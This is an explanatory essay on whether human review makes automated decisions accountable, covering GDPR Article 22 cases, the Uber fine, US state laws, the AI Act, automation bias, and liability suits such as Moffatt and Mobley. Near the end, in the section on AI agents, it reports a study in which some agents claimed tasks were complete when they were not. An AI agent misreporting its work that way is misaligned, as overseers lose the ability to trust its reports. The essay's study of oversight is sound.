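The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain how it applies to an office whose officers read scores from the office's own system. The phrase "almost all cases" is also hard to apply to accurate systems. If the invented system is right in 96 of 100 cases, an officer who makes no mistakes would agree with it in those 96, and a court that looked only at how often she agreed might mistake her for a nominal reviewer. The court would also need to know what she did in the other four cases.

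Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to scoring more often. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations.

### What explanation does the person get?

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness too low. According to the judgment, published by BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which could not explain why she had failed the check. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information. The company supplied nothing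 further, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling sided with the company.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, summarises the court's February 2025 ruling on what such a company must tell the person it assessed. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

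The court requires an account of what caused the decision, not just a plausible justification. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its written reasoning can omit what influenced its output. According to the legal news site Mondaq, draft Dutch guidance from April 2026 suggests that it may be practically impossible to make compliant automated decisions with an opaque language model. That may be too pessimistic, since an office can still rerun a claim with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes. But CK's case shows why a claimant might not trust the office to choose which fact to change.

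After CK won her case in Austria, she waited more than five years for a ruling on what she was entitled to. A right to an explanation that takes this long to enforce is of little use to someone who needs a phone next week.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 is the €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber on 17 August 2026 for automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of a group of Uber drivers, eventually 171 of them. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber twice as a result of the complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

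Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare or trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete, and suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings fell too low and, according to the regulator, permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process and has since stopped the violations.

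*Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French authority, CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the regulators did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber disputes part of this account. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Uber says the fraud suspensions at issue ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics'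 *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. If Uber can show that employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, the court may have to decide whether their review was meaningful. Uber could also argue that a short suspension does not affect a driver significantly enough to fall under Article 22, though a driver who pays rent from each week's fares would probably disagree.

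In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had dismissed over suspected fraud. Uber's staff had played some part in the dismissals, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement was much more than symbolic. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. That October a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

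The 2026 fine is serious, at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. But it came six years after the complaint and does not compensate any driver. The Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the value of all announced GDPR fines was annulled or under challenge, so Uber may eventually pay much less.

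In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation would be able to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. Under that rule, Uber could more easily have argued that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, though it would still have had to inform them and offer human review. The proposal was not yet law in early November 2026.

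### Human review on request

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Organisations may now make such decisions on wider legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests, although stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that organisations must tell people about these decisions and give them a way to contest them, with human review if they want it. The law firm warns that Uber's process might have been unlawful in the UK too.

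For most decisions, then, the UK has moved from having a human decide to having a human review. The change also shifts work to the claimant. If only a tenth of the people wrongly refused by the invented system appealed, as assumed earlier, no human would look at the other 3,600 cases.

Colorado reached the same conclusion in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which replaced the state's earlier AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers decisions in areas including jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Someone who gets an adverse result can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

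Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is unusually detailed. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must be trained for the task. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. She must also know what the output is for, its main limitations, the categories of data that went into it, and the principal factors that produced it. The organisation does not have to show her source code or other trade secrets.

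The state's Department of Law proposed more detailed rules in August 2026. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer her decision, and the organisation would have to protect her from retaliation. She could not use any automated decision tool in the review. The organisation would have to finish within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence, and suspend the adverse result in the meantime where possible.

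The proposals would also limit the exception for commercial reasonableness. An organisation that refuses to review a decision would have to prove, with specific evidence, that review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the rules would presume that review was reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the result. The proposals were still open to amendment when Duane Morris described them, and the attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

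The ban on automated help in the review prevents a reviewer from asking the same system whether it was right. But it might also stop her from using a tool that finds the one relevant payslip among 300 pages, and she may miss that payslip if she is short of time.

The most useful difference between Colorado's law and the GDPR is how they treat an organisation that adds a human to its process. Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. California's privacy regulations work similarly, applying to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Both give organisations a reason to overstate their reviewers' influence, and the person affected is badly placed to find out. Colorado's law instead applies whenever an automated output "materially influences" a decision. As Mondaq points out, even genuine human review doesn't necessarily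 remove a system from the law's scope, so an organisation gains little by adding someone just to sign off on decisions.

### A doctor must make the refusal

Two American states require a human decision-maker in health insurance. Under a California law in force since 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

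Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. The law does not govern Medicare Advantage plans, because federal rules displace most state regulation of them.

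Both laws allow software to approve care without a doctor, and this changes how requiring a human affects the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose the invented benefits system refuses 20,000 claims a year, 4,000 of them wrongly, and the law requires an officer to decide each of those cases herself. She can only confirm a refusal or turn it into an approval, so she can't raise wrongful refusals above 4,000. If she caught half of the mistakes, 2,000 would remain, compared with 8,000 if officers decided every claim from the start.

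Under such a rule, the office would also have to pay officers to read 20,000 files, claimants might wait longer, and some people who should be refused would get money. But everyone who most needs a human's reasons would get them, with no increase in wrongful refusals. The objection that human decision-makers sacrifice accuracy is therefore much weaker against requiring a human to make every refusal than against requiring one to make every decision.

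The benefit depends on whether the doctor or officer really judges the case. A medical director who skims a summary before agreeing with the software has arguably not relied "solely" on its recommendation. California's requirements are harder to satisfy by skimming, because they list particular records that the professional must consider and that an investigator can ask about.

### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

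The EU's AI Act focuses more on the people who oversee a system than on those who decide individual cases. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Annex III lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use, so the Act would cover the invented office's system if the office were in the EU.

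Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation if a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions that a human made with AI advice, whereas the right in CK's case depended on the decision being automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

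Article 86 itself gives a claimant no power to have a decision changed, even if she learns that the system misjudged her case. It therefore provides answerability but not contestability. The deployer also owes the explanation as an organisation, so no particular official has to give it.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The status of Article 86 in the meantime is less clear, because it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed duties but relies on the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

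### What makes a review meaningful?

The laws agree that a human must be able to change the result. They differ much more over what she must know.

| Law | When a human must act | What the law or official guidance asks of the human | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request where an exception applies | Authority and competence to change the decision, after considering all relevant data | Deciding human, with a reviewing human under the exceptions |
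| UK Act of 2025 | On request, for most decisions | Meaningful involvement, which the Act defines only loosely | Reviewing human |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request, if commercially reasonable | Authority to override, training, primary evidence, and knowledge of the system's limits and main factors | Reviewing human |
| California insurance law | Before a medical-necessity refusal | A relevant licence, and consideration of the patient's history and own doctor's advice | Deciding human, for refusals only |
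| Arizona HB 2175 | Before a medical-necessity refusal | Individual review and independent medical judgement | Deciding human, for refusals only |
| EU AI Act | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support | None of the three, though the deployer owes an explanation |

It is hard for an outsider to verify that a reviewer has the authority her job description gives her. Mondaq suggests that never departing from the system's recommendations may support an inference that she is a rubber stamp. This is a reasonable warning sign, but an employer could avoid it by telling reviewers to overrule the system now and then, which would produce new errors without any extra thought. Colorado's evidence requirements are a better test because an investigator can check whether the reviewer opened the payslips, and the proposed rules would make organisations keep records that help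 to show this.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, although time may matter more than any of the listed qualifications. Even a trained and independent reviewer with full authority can't consider the primary evidence in a 40-page file if her employer allows her only three minutes. A fixed minimum would be crude, since a wrong date of birth takes seconds to correct, but a regulator could compare the length of the files with the time reviewers spent on them.

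The laws also give little support to the third conclusion, the answering official. They impose duties on organisations and on the people who handle individual cases, but none makes a named person answer for how a system performs across all its decisions. The closest European rule comes from the SCHUFA judgment, in which the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies. A minister or regulator could use that duty to ask why 4,000 people a year lose benefits they are owed, but the law doesn't specify which official must answer.

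## Humans who answer for decisions they did not make

When no law makes a particular official answer for a system's record, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest when something went wrong. Critics who care about accountability as much as the argument's defenders do therefore object that an office can put a person into an automated process to make somebody accountable, and that she may take the blame for decisions she had no real part in. Claimants then have someone to blame but no explanation of the decision, and the people who chose the system avoid questions they ought to face.

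### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down just before the impact, and police later said she had been streaming a television show. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian.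 Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She was partly to blame, since she might have braked if she had been watching the road. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them and then taking over within seconds. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem". Uber gave its driver a job that people predictably do badly, and only she faced prosecution when she failed at it.

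A moral crumple zone can result from rules that nobody designed to shift blame, whereas ordinary scapegoating requires someone to pick a victim. American aviation regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the autopilot gives the pilot that time but the plane crashes because of a miscommunication between them, the autopilot has met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Elish credits automation with making flying much safer and is not arguing against it.

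Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could detect the fault only when patients said they felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A benefits officer may have less protection, even though a wrongful refusal also rarely reaches the news immediately, because if she signed the letter, hers is the first name that a claimant or journalist finds.

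### Real and apparent human involvement

A signature can also mislead the claimant about who decided. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human has any meaningful influence over a case from whether one appears to.

| | A human influences the case | No human influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to | *Manifest humanity*, as in most court hearings | *Skeuomorphic humanity*, as with a clerk who can't depart from the rules |
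| No human appears to | *Faux automation*, as when hidden workers do what users take to be a computer's job | *Full automation*, as in a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. In one example, a driver trying to register his car shows a motor vehicle clerk proof of insurance on his phone, and the clerk tells him that the rules require paper, with no exceptions. Because he is talking to a person, the driver thinks a good argument might work, but the clerk has no power to accept one. The example involves no AI, and bureaucracies had clerks without the power to make exceptions long before they had software.

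A nominal reviewer is in the same category as the clerk. Her signature encourages refused claimants to write to her, though she can't change anything. It also misleads the public. Councillors who believe that officers decide the claims have little reason to ask for the software's error rate.

Faux automation hides people who ought to answer for decisions. If users think software removed their posts when a moderator did, they complain about the algorithm, and nobody asks who the moderators are or how the company trains them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues struggled to think of a case where hiding the responsible person would be desirable. Their closest examples were firing squads, where one rifle may hold a blank so that each member can deny having fired the fatal shot, and unsigned court opinions. Unlike a firing squad, a court that issues an unsigned opinion still answers for it as a body.

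They accept that a human without power over a decision can still be worth having. Many people think a doctor should deliver a grave prognosis in person even if a machine made it, and some claimants might prefer to hear bad news from a person. That is a reason to employ someone to deliver the news, but not to let the claimant think this person made the decision.

### Do reviewers use their judgment?

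Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight. It found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Its evidence came from the years before chatbots, when the typical tool was a risk score. Experiments with newer systems suggest that the problem persists.

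Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants with no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of choices. They were not hiring for real jobs, and a manager who had to work with the new employee might take more care. But the result counts against any plan that relies on a manager like Herbert to notice discrimination one ranking at a time.

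Professional training may not be enough either. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them saw a language model's suggestions for six cases and were free to ignore them, but for half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the rest scored 85 per cent. The trial was small.

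The palliative care review *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites some studies in which clinicians working with AI diagnosed more accurately than either did alone. It also cites experimental evidence that putting a human in the loop makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations, but does not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

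Deference can reduce errors. A reviewer who agreed with every output of the invented benefits system would be wrong 4 per cent of the time, half as often as the officers. But she could tell a claimant nothing beyond what the system produced. Over-reliance can therefore make an office more accurate and still defeat the purpose of having a person answer for its decisions.

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved fairly simple software. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a program to flag mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the treatment billed. Its doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program sped up payments to doctors and that patients had already received the treatment. If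 so, the denials did not block access to care, but patients could still be left with the bill, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot explain why it was denied.

In a June 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human oversight of medical AI as symbolic reassurance. They argue that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly, and that a lone reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular combinations of groups. Oversight rules then make individuals responsible and obscure the part institutions played. Their remedies include giving community bodies the power to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The article does not measure how often oversight fails, though the Cigna figures fit its argument well.

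### When is a person really answerable?

Three medical researchers, in a commentary that Duke Health summarises, name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. These are conditions for keeping patients safe. A person who must also answer to the patient needs a slightly different set:

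1. *Knowledge of the case.* She has seen the evidence, as well as the output and the system's known weaknesses.
2. *Time* to consider that evidence.
3. *Authority to refuse* the recommendation.
4. *Protection for refusing*, so that disagreement does not cost her more than agreement.
5. *Her own view of the reasons*, which she could defend if the system had never existed.

Employers can easily overlook the fourth condition. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. She has the authority to overrule the tool, but if she does, she must document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not ordering a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, she may be liable for the delay. Accepting the output is safer for her, even though it may lead to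 an unnecessary and harmful procedure. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for the same written reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the tool, and by promising not to discipline anyone for reasonably overruling it.

The fifth condition follows from Shoemaker's and Smith's view that people answer for their own judgments. It is hard for outsiders to verify that a reviewer has met this condition, but she could leave some evidence by writing her findings before she sees the output, as Nevada's referees could.

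If all five conditions hold, it is fair to question the reviewer about the decision and to penalise her if she was careless. If any is missing, the questions should go first to whoever set her workload, limited her authority or punished the last person who disagreed. Penalising her for the decision itself would be scapegoating. *Beyond Automation* similarly argues that regulators should not allocate responsibility by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic process.

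A nominal reviewer is still responsible for some things. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading them can fairly be asked why she signed. Uber's safety driver can answer for looking away from the road, but not for the disabled brakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly holds doctors responsible for how they interpret an output for a particular patient, but not wholly responsible when they can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect that the system's performance has drifted. Patients may still blame the doctor. In an international survey that the article cites, 92.3 per cent of patients considered a specialist's oversight necessary, and a patient who expects that oversight will probably blame the specialist when it fails.

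### How many reviewers would 100,000 cases take?

Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. Suppose each officer in the invented benefits office clears thirty files in a seven-hour day, or about 14 minutes per file, and works 220 days a year. The office then needs about 15 officers. If it buys the AI system and keeps three of them to approve every decision, each must handle about 150 files a day, with under three minutes for each file.

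| What the reviewers read | Minutes per file | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 decisions | 1 | 1,667 | 1.1 |
| All 100,000 decisions | 3 | 5,000 | 3.2 |
| All 100,000 decisions | 14 | 23,333 | 15.2 |
| 20,000 refusals | 14 | 4,667 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 refusals | 30 | 10,000 | 6.5 |

At Cigna's pace, one person could sign all 100,000 decisions in under a week.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) draws a general conclusion from this problem. An organisation with enough people to review each decision carefully enough to justify it as their own would not need the automation, because those people could make the decisions themselves. The third row of the table supports this conclusion, since careful review of every decision takes as many people as the office started with.

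His argument fails if reviewers read only the refusals. Three people could then give each refusal as much time as an officer gives a file now, and the office would still save twelve salaries. They would see every error, since the invented office's only errors are wrongful refusals. One refusal in five is wrong, compared with one file in 25 overall, so reading only refusals should make it easier to stay alert. In a real office some approvals would be wrong too, but those mistakes don't hurt the claimant at the time, and she is unlikely to demand reasons for them.

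### Would better-resourced review be enough?

A defender of human decision-makers can reply that bad review is a reason to pay for good review, just as a badly run hospital is a reason to fund it properly. The arithmetic partly supports this reply, at least for refusals. More money can give reviewers time and access to the file. Giving them authority and protection costs less, but the employer has to be willing to do it. Clyde doubts that companies will be, because a review department can get them out of stricter legal duties whether or not it changes any decisions.

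Spending money is less certain to produce reviewers who form their own views. The doctors in Pakistan had training, and the errors still affected their answers. Elish points out that skills fade when automation takes over, and that two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, had flown mostly highly automated planes. An office that stops deciding claims will eventually have no staff who have decided one. It could slow this loss by having reviewers decide some claims from scratch. Deciding a thousand files a year this way would take about 233 hours, less than a sixth of one person's time.

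Good reviewers might also make the results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. These tests don't cover all of clinical work, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask another question. A benefits reviewer who only rereads the documents the system used is closer to the test conditions than one who phones the landlord.

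Abulibdeh and colleagues note that clinicians in many poorer countries see extraordinarily large numbers of patients, and that rules which assume a human is always available may increase the risks there. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a broader criticism by the law professor Nicholson Price, who thinks the current system relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely.

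An office could test the reply on its own staff by planting a few hundred files with known errors among the real ones, giving some reviewers 14 minutes per file and others three, and counting the errors each group caught. If the extra time made little difference, the office would be paying reviewers only for their signatures. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it, and letting the public review that evidence. The burden of proof belongs with the office, because it controls the workload and has the data. The reply therefore holds for an office that reviews a limited class of decisions and can show that its reviewers catch mistakes, but not for one that promises individual human judgment on everything.

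### Answering for an AI agent

All of this assumes that someone has a recommendation to accept or reject. But an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, and may have sent a letter or changed a record before anyone looks. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that an overseer may need to know what the agent has already done, what it will do next, and when it will stop or ask for help.

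*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Maximilian Kiener, Kevin Baum and two colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour and declines some meetings. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot is full or the topic is minor. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each message, but if she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards, the students would already have been turned away.

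They recommend that she exercise most of her control before the agent starts, by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and when it should stop and ask her. She then reads what it did and revises the agenda, since she may realise how much she cares about her students' access to her only when she sees them losing it.

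On this view, the professor answers for delegating, for the limits she set, and for whether she checked as often as the risks required, rather than for each message as though she had written it. Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener and his colleagues reply that the professor had that opportunity when she chose her precautions. Like the lorry driver in Kiener's earlier example, she therefore owes an explanation even if she is not to blame. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the company that supplied the agent must also answer, but this does not reduce what the professor owes.

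The five conditions still apply, but to the delegation rather than to each case. The official needs to know the agent's weaknesses, have time to read its record, be able to narrow its powers or switch it off, be safe from reprisal if she does, and have her own view of what it should be doing. Suppose the benefits office used an agent to request missing documents and close claims when nobody replied. Each closure might follow the rules, yet most might affect people who had recently moved house. An official could give those people a real answer if she had told the agent to stop when closures rose sharply and had read a sample each week, but not if she had only approved the purchase.

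Kiener and his colleagues recognise that the agenda and the inspections can also become a ritual, in which an employer produces documents that nobody reads. They cite a study of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported a task as complete when it was not, so an official who relies on an agent's own reports may learn nothing. Kiener and his colleagues conclude that people should hold off deploying high-risk agents that nobody can properly oversee.

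Their account covers one person who supervises her own agent. It does not extend to institutions or to shared supervision, and a benefits office would involve both. A manager might set the agent's limits, a contractor might configure it, and a junior officer might read the logs. If the office then named the junior officer as the person responsible, it would create another moral crumple zone. She can fairly answer for the logs she read or failed to read, but only someone who could have refused to use the agent can answer for the decision to use it.

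## Placing accountability in developers and deployers

The person who could have refused to use an AI system usually works for an organisation with money, lawyers and its own legal identity. Some critics of human review would make that organisation, or the company that built the system, answer for the system's decisions instead of requiring a person in each case. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to institutions for largely the same reason. If this approach works, the fourth premise of the accountability argument is false, and the benefits office could automate all 100,000 decisions and still be answerable to its claimants.

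Organisations can at least be held legally liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an AI system can cause harm but can't be liable for it because it is not a legal person, whereas people and most institutions can be held liable. How much this helps someone the office has refused depends on which legal route she takes.

### Suing the deployer for carelessness

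Most legal systems let a person claim compensation from someone whose carelessness harmed her. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her loss. The invented office would have a good defence, because it replaced officers who wrongly refused 8,000 people a year with a system that wrongly refuses 4,000. If it tested the system properly, a judge might well find that it took care, and the 4,000 would then have lost their money through nobody's fault. Their claims become weaker as the system becomes more accurate, so fault liability helps least in the cases the accountability argument is about.

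English law makes a benefits office even harder to sue. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, an officer refused a man unemployment benefit, and the man won his appeal and then sued for negligence. The Court of Appeal held that the officer owed him no duty of care, largely because Parliament had given him a right of appeal. Anyone who wants liability to replace the review of individual cases has to address this reasoning.

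In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants still depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

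### Strict liability for defective software

Under strict liability the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. If several companies are liable, she can recover the whole sum from any one of them without working out what each did.

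This remedy is strong, but it does not cover her loss. The directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of personal data files. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can claim compensation, but a woman who loses her housing benefit can't, and neither could April, the job applicant whom the hiring software ranked last.

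Strict liability also produces few reasons for an individual decision. The court asks whether the product was safe enough, and a safe enough product can still get one person's case wrong.

### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel, and its staff refused him the discount. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

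In *Moffatt*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers, because the chatbot was part of its website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The legal ground was the airline's own negligence, although people often cite the case as one about liability for an AI agent's acts.

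Air Canada had to respond to Moffatt's complaint, and the tribunal awarded him roughly the discount the airline's staff had refused. He never learned why the chatbot was wrong, but he didn't need to, because he could compare a screenshot of its answer with the published policy. A claimant refused because of a system's prediction has no published policy to check that prediction against. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, though few companies have since wanted to repeat Air Canada's argument.

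### Mobley and the hiring software

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Many employers use its platform to screen applicants, and Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. Hill (2026) reports in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* that the suit targets the software provider, not the employers. Workday denies the allegations.

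Suing Workday makes sense because each employer saw one rejected application, and only Workday could see them all. But anti-discrimination law mostly binds employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software.

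Later rulings have mostly favoured the applicants. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* describes Lin's order of 22 June 2026, which allowed the applicants' claims under California's employment discrimination law and one applicant's disability claim to proceed. She dismissed another applicant's new race claim because the applicant had not asked permission to add it. Workday had objected that California law did not apply, since many of the applicants live and sought jobs outside the state. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court accepted for now the allegation that the scoring and the rejections originated in Workday's Californian operations. This resembles the SCHUFA judgment, in which the European court also focused on the organisation that produced the score rather than the one that sent the refusal. Morse's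 (2026) *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* reports that in July 2026 the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows age discrimination claims.

More than three years after Mobley sued, none of these rulings has decided whether the tools discriminate. His main claims are for *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. To win, the applicants must show a pattern across many people. That would test for bias better than any single manager could, and a court could order Workday to change tools that many employers use. Mobley would still not know why he was rejected for any particular job, and those jobs were filled years ago.

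### What liability gives the person refused

| Route | Reasons for her own case | Questioning | Sanction | A changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Only what helps to prove carelessness | Yes, if the case gets that far | Damages | Rarely |
| Strict product liability | Few, since the court asks about safety | Yes, with court-ordered disclosure | Damages, but not for a lost benefit | No |
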